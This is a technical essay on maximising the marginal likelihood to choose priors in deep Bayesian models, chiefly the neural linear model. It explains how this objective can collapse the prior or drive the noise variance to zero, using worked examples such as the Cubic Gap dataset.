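# The Marginal Likelihood as a Training Objective for Deep Bayesian Models, and When It Stops Producing Expressive Priors

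## Deep Bayesian models, their priors and the marginal likelihood

A neural network is a function with many adjustable quantities, called weights. Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights that fits a set of examples, and the network then returns a single answer for any new input, however little that input resembles the examples. Bayesian statistics instead puts a probability distribution over the possible settings of the weights. Each prediction then comes with a spread of possible answers, which should be wide wherever the examples don't determine the answer. A deep Bayesian model is a neural network with several layers in which at least some of the weights have such a distribution.

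Every Bayesian model starts from a distribution called the prior. Choosing one for a neural network is difficult because few people have beliefs about individual weights. A common approach is to consider a family of priors and pick the one that gives the observed data the highest probability. This probability is called the marginal likelihood. Statisticians have long used it to set one or two numbers, such as the typical size of the weights. Deep models make it possible to fit thousands of network weights by the same rule, but researchers disagree about whether the rule still works at that scale.

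### Prior, posterior and marginal likelihood

MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, writes Bayes' rule in words:

posterior = likelihood × prior / evidence

The prior is the distribution over the model's parameters before any data are observed. The likelihood is the probability of the data under a particular setting of the parameters. Multiplying the two and dividing by the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence, gives the posterior, which is the distribution over the parameters given the data. The marginal likelihood here is only the constant that makes the posterior probabilities sum to one, so anyone fitting a single model can ignore it.

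It starts to matter when there are several models to compare. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, define it through an imaginary experiment: draw the parameters at random from the prior, let the model generate a dataset, and ask how probable it is that the actual dataset comes out. For data D and parameters w,

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

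which is the likelihood averaged over the prior. (With real-valued data it is a probability density, so it can exceed one.) Ten tosses of a coin make a small example. If the model is a fair coin, any particular sequence has probability 1 in 1,024. Now take a rival model in which the coin has an unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. Under that model a particular sequence with nine heads has probability 1 in 110, and one with five heads has probability 1 in 2,772. So nine heads favour the unknown bias and five heads favour the fair coin, even though the rival model contains the fair coin as a special case. Choosing a prior by maximising this quantity goes by the names empirical Bayes and type-II maximum likelihood.

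MacKay treats two models with the same parameters but different priors as different models, so choosing a prior by its evidence is a kind of model comparison. He points out a weakness in this approach. The "Sure Thing" hypothesis, a name he credits to E. T. Jaynes, predicts exactly the dataset that occurred and nothing else, so its evidence is huge. MacKay replies that it belongs to an immense class of equally specific hypotheses, each of which should be given a correspondingly tiny probability before the data are seen. Ranking by evidence alone omits this correction. The omission probably does little harm with a handful of sensible candidates, but a family of priors with thousands of adjustable weights may well contain something close to a Sure Thing.

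Distributions over weights are easier to picture as distributions over functions. Each draw of the weights from the prior gives one function from inputs to outputs, and the distribution of these functions is the prior predictive. Draws from the posterior give the posterior predictive in the same way, and its spread at a new input is the model's uncertainty there. Part of this spread comes from noise in the observations, which more data would not remove. The rest, called epistemic uncertainty, comes from having too little data.

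### The neural linear model

When every weight in a network has a distribution, nobody can compute the integral above exactly. This makes the marginal likelihood hard to study in such networks, because a bad result might come from the objective or from the approximation. The neural linear model avoids this problem by treating only the last layer's weights as random. *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (Ober and Rasmussen, 2019) describes it as a compromise between tractability and expressiveness.

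Suppose there are N training inputs, each with a real-valued target. The earlier layers, whose weights are θ, turn an input x into a list of L numbers, its features φ(x). This function is the feature map. Stacking the features of the training inputs as rows gives the feature matrix Φ, with N rows and L columns. One feature is usually the constant 1, which serves as an intercept. The targets y are then a weighted sum of features plus noise:

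y = Φw + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²I) and w ~ N(0, αI)

Here N(m, C) is a Gaussian distribution with mean m and covariance C, I is the identity matrix, and σ² is the noise variance. Each last-layer weight has its own Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance α, the prior scale. In some papers, α is instead the prior precision, the inverse of this variance.

Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, divide the fitting into two steps. Step one finds a single value for every weight in θ. Step two holds θ fixed and computes the posterior over w, which is again Gaussian, with covariance V and mean m:

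V⁻¹ = I/α + ΦᵀΦ/σ², and m = VΦᵀy/σ²

The inverse covariance is the sum of a prior term and a data term. The posterior predictive at any new input is also Gaussian, and its variance follows from V and the features of that input. Inverting an L × L matrix takes the most computation, so the running time grows with the cube of the number of features but only linearly with the number of training points.

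Step two is exact given θ, but it only reweights the features that step one produced. Ober and Rasmussen call θ a set of hyperparameters, the usual word for quantities that define a prior. The term is accurate because changing θ changes which functions the prior contains.

### Three objectives for the earlier layers

Maximum likelihood training first treats the last layer as ordinary weights. It fits θ and a temporary last layer w̃ jointly to maximise log N(y; Φw̃, σ²I), the log density of the observed targets. With σ² fixed, this is equivalent to minimising the squared error. Step two then replaces w̃ with the random w.

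MAP training, short for maximum a posteriori, works the same way but subtracts a penalty on the size of all the weights:

log N(y; Φw̃, σ²I) − γ(‖θ‖² + ‖w̃‖²)

The squared double bars denote the sum of the squared weights, and γ is the regularisation strength. Setting γ to zero recovers maximum likelihood. Thakur and colleagues call MAP the most common of the three choices.

Marginal likelihood training has no temporary last layer. It averages over w from the start:

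log ∫ N(y; Φw, σ²I) N(w; 0, αI) dw − γ‖θ‖²

Ober and Rasmussen give a reason to expect the penalised marginal likelihood to do better than MAP. Under MAP, the network learns its features separately from the Bayesian regression that will use them, so nothing in training favours features that help express uncertainty far from the data. They include the penalty because the marginal likelihood alone, with so many hyperparameters to adjust, tends to overfit and push the estimate of σ² towards zero. In *Scalable Bayesian Optimization Using Deep Neural Networks*, Snoek, Rippel and colleagues (2015) chose MAP because it was faster and gave similar results in their application. They point out that the marginal likelihood needs a matrix inversion at every update of the network.

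A penalty on squared weights is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. If a weight θ₁ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance s², the logarithm of its density is −θ₁²/(2s²) plus a constant. Subtracting γθ₁² from the objective is therefore the same as assuming a prior variance of 1/(2γ). A strength of γ = 10 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.22, and γ = 0.01 to about 7. Both γ and α therefore describe how large the weights are likely to be, but in different layers. Marginal likelihood training averages over the prior that α describes, whereas the prior that γ describes only moves the position of the maximum. In MAP training, the last layer is subject to both priors, with variance 1/(2γ) in step one and α in step two, and the two variances need not be equal.

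The penalty also partly addresses MacKay's Sure Thing argument, because it assigns a probability in advance to each setting of θ, and so to each candidate prior over functions. The correction is crude, since it favors small weights in general, regardless of what the resulting functions look like.

### The kernel view and deep kernel learning

There is a second description of the neural linear model, which leaves the weights out and refers only to function values. Write f(x) for the noise-free output φ(x)ᵀw. Since w has mean zero and covariance αI, the covariance between the outputs at two inputs x and x′ is α φ(x)ᵀφ(x′). At the training inputs these covariances form the matrix αΦΦᵀ, and adding the noise gives

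y ~ N(0, αΦΦᵀ + σ²I)

The marginal likelihood is the density of this Gaussian at the observed targets.

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with covariances given by a kernel function. The neural linear model is thus a Gaussian process with a kernel built from L features. Every function drawn from it is a weighted sum of those L features, which makes it more limited than most Gaussian processes. The popular radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), corresponds to infinitely many features and makes outputs similar when their inputs are within roughly one length-scale, ℓ, of each other.

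In *Deep Kernel Learning*, Wilson, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2015) apply a base kernel, such as the RBF, to the outputs of a neural network g instead of the raw inputs, so that k(x, x′) becomes k(g(x), g(x′)). They fit the weights of g and the parameters of the base kernel jointly, as hyperparameters, by maximising the marginal likelihood. For one of their datasets, with 128 input dimensions and 2,565 training points, the layer sizes they report imply roughly 650,000 network weights. They expected the marginal likelihood to calibrate the model's complexity automatically, without regularisation or cross-validation.

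*Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* (Wilson, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists several alternatives to joint training from scratch, including pretraining the network and freezing it, and starting the marginal likelihood optimisation from a pretrained network.

### History and present use

MacKay attributed the evidence framework to Stephen Gull and John Skilling and traced Bayesian model comparison back to Harold Jeffreys in 1939. In his 1992 companion paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, he applied the approach to neural networks and reported a good correlation between evidence and generalisation for models well matched to their problem. In 2010 Lazaro Gredilla and Figueiras Vidal, in *Marginalized Neural Network Mixtures for Large-Scale Regression*, addressed the amount of computation Gaussian processes need on massive datasets. Juengermann,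 Laasri and Merkle (2022), in *An Overview of Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Infinite Neural Networks*, credit them with introducing the neural linear model, under the name marginalised neural networks, and credit Snoek and colleagues with reintroducing it in 2015. Snoek and colleagues wanted a replacement for the Gaussian process that needed less computation in Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses predictive uncertainty to decide which experiment to run next. Deep kernel learning appeared later that year and was published at a conference in 2016.

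Researchers still use the marginal likelihood as a training objective. *Multi-stage model predictive control for slug flow crystallizers using uncertainty-aware surrogate models* (2025), a control-engineering paper about an industrial method of growing crystals, fits networks with a Bayesian last layer by maximising the marginal likelihood and uses their predictive variance to measure uncertainty.

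Papers differ on how well a Bayesian last layer captures uncertainty. Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, compared it with a more computationally demanding method that replaces the network with a linear approximation in all of its weights. The two gave comparable uncertainty across regression, classification and language tasks. Their theory found that the last layer alone did worse in one regime, where the number of data points far exceeds the network's width, but this gap vanished after training in their experiments. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) argues that a variational (approximate) version of the last-layer method cannot forecast uncertainty properly where data are sparse. These findings are compatible, because a last layer may match a more demanding approximation on average over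 many tasks and still be overconfident in regions with no data.

### Expressive priors and the Cubic Gap data

Ober and Rasmussen built a small dataset on which such overconfidence is easy to see. Thakur and colleagues reused it and call it the "Cubic Gap" example. Its 100 training inputs are drawn uniformly from the two intervals [−4, −2] and [2, 4], so there are no observations between −2 and 2. The target is y = x³ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3, which is modest compared with the curve's range of −64 to −8 on the left and 8 to 64 on the right.

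A sensible model should be more uncertain in that gap than in the clusters on either side, a property called in-between uncertainty. A second dataset from Thakur and colleagues, which adds the term 20 exp(−x²) sin(10x) to the cubic, shows why. The extra term contributes at most about 0.4 at the edges of the gap, well below the noise, but reaches almost 20 near the middle. Since the two curves are practically indistinguishable at the training inputs but very different in the gap, a narrow uncertainty band there would rule out one of them without evidence.

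It is harder to decide how wide the band should be, and the data can't determine this. Thakur and colleagues judge the width against a Gaussian process with a hand-chosen kernel and a fully Bayesian network fitted by a slow sampling method. Both are reasonable references, but each depends on its own prior.

The width in the gap has to come from the prior. Here, a prior is expressive if the functions drawn from it differ from one another away from the training inputs as well as near them. For width in the gap, they must also differ there in ways that the clusters of points on either side do not determine. Straight lines with random slope and intercept differ from one another everywhere, but a cluster on each side of the gap fixes the line, including its value in the middle. In a neural linear model, some combination of the features must therefore be close to zero on both clusters and clearly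 different from zero between them. Whether such a combination exists depends on the feature map, and so on θ.

On this example Ober and Rasmussen used networks with two hidden layers of 50 units each, which have 2,650 weights and intercepts in θ and 51 random weights in the last layer. The prior scale and the noise variance are two more parameters. With 100 data points, maximising the marginal likelihood over those two alone is very different from maximising it over them and θ together, 2,652 parameters in all.

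## How the marginal likelihood chooses the scale of the prior

Suppose the parameters θ of a neural linear model's earlier layers are fixed. The feature matrix Φ is then fixed too, which leaves only the prior scale α and the noise variance σ² to choose. Maximizing the marginal likelihood usually works well here, but it can shrink the prior to a single function. This can happen with just one feature and an unlucky draw of the noise.

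### Two forms of the log marginal likelihood

Write C for αΦΦᵀ + σ²I, the covariance of the targets after averaging over w. The log of their Gaussian density is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log|C| − (N/2) log 2π

where |C| is the determinant of C. Rasmussen (2022), in *GP Marginal Likelihood and Hyperparameters*, calls the first term the data fit and the second a complexity penalty.

The other form keeps the last-layer weights in view. Bayes' rule can be rearranged as p(y) = p(y | w) p(w) / p(w | y), which holds at every value of w. The posterior mean m is the convenient place to evaluate it, because the posterior density there is just (2π)^(−L/2) |V|^(−1/2), where V is the posterior covariance. Taking logs gives

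log p(y) = −‖y − Φm‖²/(2σ²) − ‖m‖²/(2α) − (N/2) log σ² − (L/2) log α + ½ log|V| − (N/2) log 2π

Neal (2012), in *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining*, reaches the same formula by completing the square. The formula's first two terms add up to the data fit of the N-dimensional form, and the next three to its complexity penalty.

The term ½ log|V| has a plus sign because the posterior density is in the denominator. Ober and Rasmussen, who write w_N and V_N for m and V, print it with a minus sign in their appendix. The sign matters in code because with a minus sign the expression grows without limit as α goes to zero.

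### Data fit, complexity and the Occam effect

The smallest useful example has one feature and two training points. The feature equals 1 at both inputs, both targets are 1, and σ² = 1, so φ = (1, 1) and y = (1, 1). The log marginal likelihood is then

log p(y) = −1/(1 + 2α) − ½ log(1 + 2α) − log 2π

| α | Data fit | Complexity | Log marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 0.00 | −2.84 |
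| 0.5 | −0.50 | −0.35 | −2.68 |
| 1 | −0.33 | −0.55 | −2.72 |
| 100 | −0.005 | −2.65 | −4.49 |

The last column includes the constant −log 2π, about −1.84, and small discrepancies are due to rounding. A larger α always improves the data fit, since a prior that allows large weights can explain large targets. But it also spreads the prior's probability over more possible datasets, which leaves less for each because the total must stay at one. At α = 100, typical targets under the prior are around 10 in size, positive or negative, and most of the probability goes to datasets quite unlike (1, 1). This automatic penalty on flexible models is often called Occam's razor. The marginal likelihood balances the penalty against the data fit and is highest at α = 0.5.

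The weight-space form gives the same totals. At α = 0.5 the posterior mean is 0.5 and the posterior variance is 0.25. The residuals and the size of the weight each contribute −0.25 to the data fit, for a total of −0.50. The complexity term is ½ log(0.25/0.5), or −0.35. The ratio in the logarithm is the posterior variance divided by the prior variance, so the penalty depends on how much the data narrow the prior. MacKay's "Occam factor" includes both this contraction and the ‖m‖² term, so he counts the size of the weight as part of complexity, while Rasmussen counts it as part of the data fit.

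Complexity in this sense depends on the range of functions a model can produce and has little to do with the number of weights. In one of MacKay's demonstrations, adding more bell-shaped basis functions of fixed width did not keep increasing the penalty, because they hardly changed that range. In a polynomial model, each extra term did widen the range, and the evidence rose to a peak and then declined as terms were added.

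The penalty on large α comes almost entirely from predictions made before any data arrive. Lotfi and colleagues point out that the marginal likelihood is the probability of the first data point, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. In the two-point example, the first target contributes −1.46 to the log marginal likelihood at α = 0.5 and −3.23 at α = 100. The second contributes −1.23 at α = 0.5 and −1.26 at α = 100. After one observation, the broad prior leads to predictions almost as good as the narrow prior's, but its marginal likelihood still includes the low probability it gave the first target. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that a prior can have a poor marginal likelihood and still lead to a good posterior.

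The choice of α also affects the reported uncertainty. After observing both points, the model with α = 100 estimates the weight at 0.995 with variance 0.50. With the tuned value α = 0.5, the estimate is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. Tuning on just two observations has halved the epistemic variance at these inputs.

### MacKay's fixed point

Setting the derivative of the weight-space form with respect to α to zero gives a condition that the best α must satisfy. The posterior mean m also changes with α, but this has no first-order effect, because m already maximises the sum of the two data-fit terms. What remains is

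−L/(2α) + tr(V)/(2α²) + ‖m‖²/(2α²) = 0

where tr(V), the trace, is the sum of the posterior variances of the weights. Rearranging gives

α = ‖m‖²/ν, with ν = L − tr(V)/α

A weight adds almost 1 to ν when the data determine it precisely, because its posterior variance is then far below α, and adds nothing when the data carry no information about it, because its posterior variance is then still α. So ν, which lies between 0 and L, is the effective number of weights determined by the data. The formula is then an ordinary variance estimate, the sum of squares divided by the number of quantities measured.

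The same calculation for the noise variance gives σ² = ‖y − Φm‖²/(N − ν). Each well-determined weight fits some of the noise, which makes the residuals smaller, and dividing by N − ν instead of N corrects for this.

Both m and ν depend on α and σ², so neither equation is an explicit solution. MacKay instead uses them as update rules. He computes m and ν, re-estimates α and σ², and repeats. In the two-point example, with σ² held at 1 and α starting at 1, the updates give 0.67, 0.57, 0.53 and approach 0.5. At α = 0.5, m = 0.5 and ν = 0.5, meaning that the data have determined half a weight, and the update leaves α unchanged because m²/ν = 0.5²/0.5 = 0.5.

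Dividing by ν instead of L makes a large difference when many weights are undetermined. MacKay's *Hyperparameters* gives an example in which four objects have measured values of 3.2, −3.2, 2.8 and −2.8, with noise variance 1, and the prior variance of the true values is unknown. Maximising the evidence gives a prior variance of about 8 and shrinks the estimates slightly, to 2.8 and 2.5 in size. Adding four unmeasured objects doesn't change this result, because they add nothing to ν. MacKay compares this with a method that averages over the prior variance first and then maximises over the eight true values. That method in effect divides by all eight, and its estimates for the measured objects fall to about 0.04 in size. He advises averaging over as many quantities as possible and maximising only over the few that remain.

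### When the best scale is zero

With a single feature, the best α has an explicit formula. Let φ be the list of the feature's values at the training inputs, and let p = φᵀy/‖φ‖ be the projection of the targets on it. Only this projection is affected by α. Under the model it is Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ² + α‖φ‖², so choosing α means fitting a variance to one observed number. The best-fitting variance is p², but no choice of α can bring the variance below σ². Therefore

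α = (p² − σ²)/‖φ‖² if p² > σ², and α = 0 otherwise

In the two-point example, p² = 2 and ‖φ‖² = 2, so the best α is again 0.5. If both targets were 0.7, p² would be 0.98 and the best α would be exactly zero.

A prior with α = 0 contains only the zero function, and so does the posterior. The predictive distribution is then N(0, σ²) at every input, however far from the data, with no epistemic uncertainty. Maximizing the marginal likelihood often sets α to zero. If the targets are pure noise, this happens about 68% of the time, because the projection falls within one standard deviation of zero that often. Even when the weight is drawn from a prior with α = 0.5, the estimate is zero for about half of datasets like the two-point example.

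Faul and Tipping, in *Analysis of Sparse Bayesian Learning*, prove a more general version for models in which every feature has its own prior scale. With the other scales held fixed, each scale has a unique value that maximizes the marginal likelihood. If a feature explains too little of what the other features leave unexplained, that value is zero and the feature drops out of the model. They present this as an advantage because it produces accurate predictors with few features. But it is a disadvantage for representing uncertainty, because each deleted feature removes one way in which functions drawn from the prior could differ.

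A neural linear model normally has one α for all L features, which makes collapse less likely. Yoshida and Watanabe (2025), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation for Lasso-Type Regularizers*, give a condition for this case. With general noise variance it reads

‖Φᵀy‖² ≤ σ²‖Φ‖²

where ‖Φ‖² is the sum of all squared entries of Φ. When it holds, the best α is zero. For pure noise the two sides are equal on average, so anything the features explain well beyond chance keeps α positive. Features from a network already trained on the same targets should pass this test easily.

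Their theorem assumes that the marginal likelihood has a single peak as α varies. They prove this for some special cases and suggest from numerical experiments that it holds for any Φ, but it fails for some. One counterexample has σ² = 1 and two perpendicular features with squared lengths 1,000 and 0.01, on which the squared projections of the targets are 0.5 and 100. The left side of the condition is 501 and the right side is about 1,000, so α should be zero, yet the log marginal likelihood is about 40 higher near α = 5,000 than at zero. In *Hyperparameters*, MacKay had described this kind of conflict, in which a strongly measured direction has a small signal, a weakly measured one has a large signal, and no single α suits both. He regarded it as a sign that the model is wrong for the data.

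More data remove the problem only if the data contain a signal. Petrone, Rousseau and Scricciolo (2012), in *Bayes and empirical Bayes*, study a closely related regression prior, for which the marginal likelihood is highest when the scale is F − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. Here F is the usual statistic for testing whether a regression explains anything. As the data grow, the probability of a zero scale vanishes unless the true coefficients are all zero. This is because, with enough data, maximising the marginal likelihood selects the prior with the highest density at the true weights. For a Gaussian prior and non-zero weights, this gives α = ‖w‖²/L, a sensible answer. If the true weights are all zero, the density there keeps rising as α shrinks. Petrone and colleagues advise against maximising over scale parameters unless strong shrinkage is wanted.

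One response is to multiply the marginal likelihood by a mild prior on the scale. *Selective and marginal selective inference for exceptional groups* (2025) does this for a prior variance v, with a density proportional to 1/((1 + v)√v). This density can't prevent v from collapsing to zero, because it is infinite at v = 0, but a density that falls to zero there would prevent the collapse. Ober and Rasmussen instead avoid maximising the marginal likelihood. They sample α and σ² in proportion to it, under uniform priors, and average the predictions.

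### Why tuning two quantities is usually safe

In *Hyperparameters*, MacKay argues for maximising because the data determine α fairly precisely and predictions depend little on its exact value. The uncertainty in log α is roughly √(2/ν). With only three well-determined weights (ν = 3) this is about 0.8, so the data fix α to within a factor of e, and he observes that predictions are often insensitive to changes of that size. The uncertainty in log σ² is √(2/(N − ν)), which is usually smaller still. He also calculates that, for large ν, using the single best α instead of averaging over it makes a negligible difference to almost every prediction. The exception is a prediction that depends on the overall size of the fitted weights, for which the stated variance is too small. The two-point example has ν = 0.5, which is far too small for this argument to apply.

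His 1992 paper gives an example with 37 data points, 60 basis functions and a known noise level. The marginal likelihood peaked at a prior variance of 0.4, with a one-standard-deviation range from 0.2 to about 0.8. He also estimated the best value using two separate test sets, each more than twice the size of the training set. The two estimates fell on either side of the peak and differed by more than the width of that range. The marginal likelihood gave a more stable estimate and needed no held-out data.

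Larger comparisons give similar results. Tew, Boley and Schmidt (2023), in *Bayes beats Cross Validation*, tuned the prior scale and noise variance of linear regressions on 24 real datasets, using the marginal likelihood together with a weak prior on the scale. They compared this method with leave-one-out cross-validation, which picks the setting that best predicts each training point from the others. Their method predicted new data about as accurately as cross-validation in most cases, and sometimes much more accurately. On a crime dataset with 5,049 features and 1,395 training points, it explained 67% of the variance in the test data, while cross-validation over a fixed grid of settings did worse than predicting the mean. But on two datasets with 1,539 features, their method did clearly worse than predicting the mean, while cross-validation did roughly as well as the mean. These scores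 measure the accuracy of the predictions, not whether the stated uncertainty was right.

Maximising the marginal likelihood also has theoretical support. Rousseau and Szabo (2015), in *Asymptotic behaviour of the empirical Bayes posteriors associated to maximum marginal likelihood*, show for a broad class of models that the posterior with a hyperparameter chosen this way converges to the truth at the same rate as one that averages over the hyperparameter. In practice, the peak of the marginal likelihood is often flat. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) maximises the marginal likelihood to set two numbers that control the tightness of its prior. In two of its three systems, the first number can double from 0.15 to 0.3, with the second adjusted to match, while the marginal likelihood stays within a factor of ten of its maximum. A flat peak is harmless as long as the predictions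 barely change along it.

All of this depends on tuning only a few quantities. MacKay proves that the true model has, on average over datasets, a higher log evidence than any other fixed model. The model must be fixed in advance because one selected after seeing the data can have higher evidence than the true model by fitting the noise. This advantage is slight for a small number of well-determined quantities. Standard large-sample theory puts it at about half a log unit each, so about one unit for α and σ² together. That is a small distortion with 100 data points, but the calculation doesn't show that the distortion stays small once we also maximise over θ.

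The protection can quickly disappear if the noise variance σ² is also free. In the two-point example, the feature fits both targets exactly, so the log marginal likelihood grows without limit as σ² approaches zero and has no maximum. With fixed features and many more data points than features, an exact fit is very unlikely, and the residuals keep σ² away from zero.

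## What maximising over the network weights does to the prior

With fixed features, the residuals usually keep the noise variance σ² above zero. Fitting θ as well makes this less certain, because training can then move the features towards the targets. In the limiting case, the network can give its features any values at the N training inputs, and the best prior has an exact formula.

### The best prior at the training inputs

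Write K for αΦΦᵀ, the prior covariance of the noise-free outputs at the training inputs. With σ² fixed, the task is to choose K to maximise

−½ yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y − ½ log|K + σ²I|

The matrix K + σ²I has N perpendicular axes with a variance along each, and none of these variances is below σ². Call the largest one λ. The data fit can't be better than −‖y‖²/(2λ), which it reaches when y lies exactly along the axis with variance λ. The complexity term can't be better than −½ log λ − ((N−1)/2) log σ², which it reaches when the other N − 1 variances equal σ². A single matrix achieves both, so only λ remains to be chosen. As with a single feature, the best variance for one observed number is its square, so λ = ‖y‖² if this exceeds σ². Subtracting the noise gives

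K = (‖y‖² − σ²) yyᵀ/‖y‖²

The matrix yyᵀ/‖y‖² is the projection onto y, so K has rank one. One feature proportional to y is enough to produce it, however many features the network has. If ‖y‖² is below σ², the best K is zero.

At the training inputs, every function drawn from this prior is a multiple of the observed targets. The multiplier is Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1 − σ²/‖y‖². The targets include noise, so if a measurement error made one target too large, every function reproduces that error, scaled by its multiplier. Any two non-zero outputs have a correlation of 1 or −1, an extreme form of the over-correlation that researchers later reported in deep kernels.

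This is a special case of a result about principal component analysis, which summarises many measured variables by a few directions of large variance. *Manifold Relevance Determination* (2017) describes a probabilistic version that averages over the weights and optimises the latent variables, which correspond to the features here. The solution consists of the leading eigenvectors of YYᵀ, where Y has one column per measured variable. *Residual Component Analysis* (2012), which credits this version to Lawrence in 2005, scales each eigenvector by √(λ − σ²), where λ is its eigenvalue. A single column of targets gives only one non-zero eigenvalue, ‖y‖², and therefore the rank-one prior.

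Comparing two one-feature priors on the Cubic Gap data gives an idea of the size of the effect. Both use the true noise variance of 9, and each is at its best scale. One has the correct feature, x³, and the other has a feature that copies the 100 noisy targets. The correct feature leaves the noise in the other 99 directions unexplained, which lowers the log marginal likelihood by about 99/2, or 49.5, on average. The copied feature leaves nothing unexplained, so its marginal likelihood is higher by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹. Half a log unit per fitted quantity was negligible for α and σ², but here it applies 99 times.

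The Occam effect doesn't prevent this, because it penalises only the variation that comes from the random weights w. Both priors vary in a single direction, so they incur almost the same penalty. Adjusting the 2,650 numbers in θ to copy the noise adds nothing to the penalty.

The formula depends on the features only through their values at the training inputs, so adding a feature that is zero at all of them leaves the marginal likelihood unchanged, even if the feature varies a great deal in the gap. Adding variance s at the training inputs in a direction perpendicular to y lowers the log marginal likelihood by ½ log(1 + s/σ²), or about 0.35 when s equals σ². The objective therefore penalises most extra features, but neither penalises nor rewards the few that would represent uncertainty only where there are no data. Predictions there depend on how the network extends its features.

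Thakur and colleagues instead state a proposition that, without a penalty on θ, multiplying the features of a ReLU network by a large enough constant always raises the marginal likelihood, so the features grow without bound. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.) The exact formula contradicts this when σ² is fixed. Multiplying the features by c is equivalent to multiplying α by c², and in the earlier two-point example the best α was 0.5. Making the feature in that example ten times larger lowers the log marginal likelihood from −2.68 to −4.16. They reason that larger features allow smaller last-layer weights with no loss of fit. This is right for a single fitted w with a penalty on its size, but averaging over w introduces a determinant that grows with the features. The misprinted sign in Ober and Rasmussen's appendix would produce the growth that the proposition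 describes, though this may be a coincidence. A penalty on θ therefore has to be justified by overfitting rather than by unbounded feature growth.

### When the noise variance is learned too

At the rank-one optimum, the log marginal likelihood is

−½ − ½ log‖y‖² − ((N−1)/2) log σ² − (N/2) log 2π

If σ² is also free, the third term makes the objective unbounded above, as in the two-point example. With 100 data points, each tenfold reduction in σ² adds 114 log units. This happens even if the prior scale isn't tuned. When one feature equals the targets and α is fixed at 1, every other term approaches a constant as σ² shrinks. The objective is also unbounded if r independent features can be combined to reproduce the targets exactly, provided r is smaller than N. The coefficient is then (N − r)/2.

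This explains the shrinking noise estimates that led Ober and Rasmussen to add their penalty. Once a network can reproduce its targets with fewer features than data points, there is no finite optimum, and a better optimiser would only bring the noise estimate closer to zero.

Giving the network several outputs can restore a finite optimum. *A Dual Formulation for Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* (2023) interprets the maximum-likelihood noise variance σ² as the mean of the variance that the model discards. With one target vector and one feature matching it, the model discards nothing, so the estimate is zero. If a network has more outputs than features and the outputs are not redundant, the shared features can't reproduce all of them, so σ² stays positive.

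### Maximising over all possible priors

The same thing happens in much simpler models. *Uniformly Most Powerful Bayesian Tests* (2013) considers a treatment that succeeds in 12 of 30 patients, where the null hypothesis is a success rate of 0.25. The alternative with the most support is the observed rate, 0.40, which makes the data about 5.1 times as probable as the null hypothesis does. A uniform prior over all rates makes them only 1.1 times as probable. Nearly all the apparent evidence for the alternative therefore comes from choosing it after seeing the result.

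The marginal likelihood is an average of likelihoods, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If every prior is allowed, the best ones put all their probability on parameter settings that maximise the likelihood. When only one setting does so, the best prior is a point mass there. In *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025) prove this for neural networks and note that the posterior then equals the prior. The data can't change the prior because the likelihood is the same everywhere the prior has any probability.

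Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues nevertheless regard the result as a justification for deep ensembles, which train several networks from different random starts and average their predictions. A flexible network usually has many settings that fit equally well, and a prior spread over several of them is also optimal. Such a prior could be expressive, since networks that agree at the training inputs may disagree elsewhere. But the marginal likelihood is the same whether the prior covers one solution or a diverse set. They acknowledge that it doesn't determine which of these priors gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that all of them may be too strong because they trivialise Bayesian inference.

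Statisticians had already found the same collapse with two hyperparameters. Petrone and colleagues consider repeated measurements of an unknown number θ with a Gaussian prior of mean m and variance τ². Maximising the marginal likelihood over m alone centres the prior on the sample mean but leaves the posterior with a sensible width. Maximising over both m and τ² always gives τ² = 0, so the posterior is a point mass at the sample mean. The same holds for any family of single-peaked priors with adjustable location and width, if a maximum-likelihood estimate exists. They conclude that such families should not be used with this method.

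More data does not always help. Petrone and colleagues also describe a model, originally due to Bahadur, in which the maximum-likelihood estimate tends to infinity whatever the true value is. Any fixed prior that gives every possible value some probability still leads to a posterior that converges to the true value. But a prior chosen by marginal likelihood from a sufficiently flexible family becomes a point mass at the maximum-likelihood estimate, so the resulting posterior never converges to the true value.

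The argument depends on having only one draw from the prior. Klebanov, Sikorski and colleagues (2016), in *Objective Priors in the Empirical Bayes Framework*, consider many individuals, each with their own parameter drawn from a shared prior. With M individuals, a discrete prior with at most M points maximises the marginal likelihood. *Compound decisions and empirical Bayes via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2026) shows that this prior may need more than one point. For example, suppose eight of ten measurements with unit noise variance are 0 and the others are 4 and −4. A prior with probability 0.8 at 0 and 0.1 at each of 4 and −4 has a marginal likelihood at least 14,000 times that of any point mass. In a neural linear model, however, all N targets share one draw of w, so 100 data points from one regression problem count as a single individual when learning the prior.

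The neural linear model can't represent the point mass, because its prior always has mean zero. The closest it can get is the rank-one prior, whose log marginal likelihood is lower than the point mass's by ½ + ½ log(‖y‖²/σ²). On the Cubic Gap data the difference is about 5.2, which is small compared with the 49.5 gained by copying the noise.

Lotfi and colleagues make the prior mean flexible too, using a small neural network as the mean function of a Gaussian process with an RBF kernel. When they train the network on the marginal likelihood, the learned mean overfits the training data, and the predictions outside the training region are poor and overconfident. They point out that the mean doesn't appear in the Occam factor, only in the data fit term, (y − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(y − μ), which is zero when the mean μ equals the targets. If the kernel's scale is also free, the Occam factor makes the problem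 worse, since it is largest when the kernel contributes no variance.

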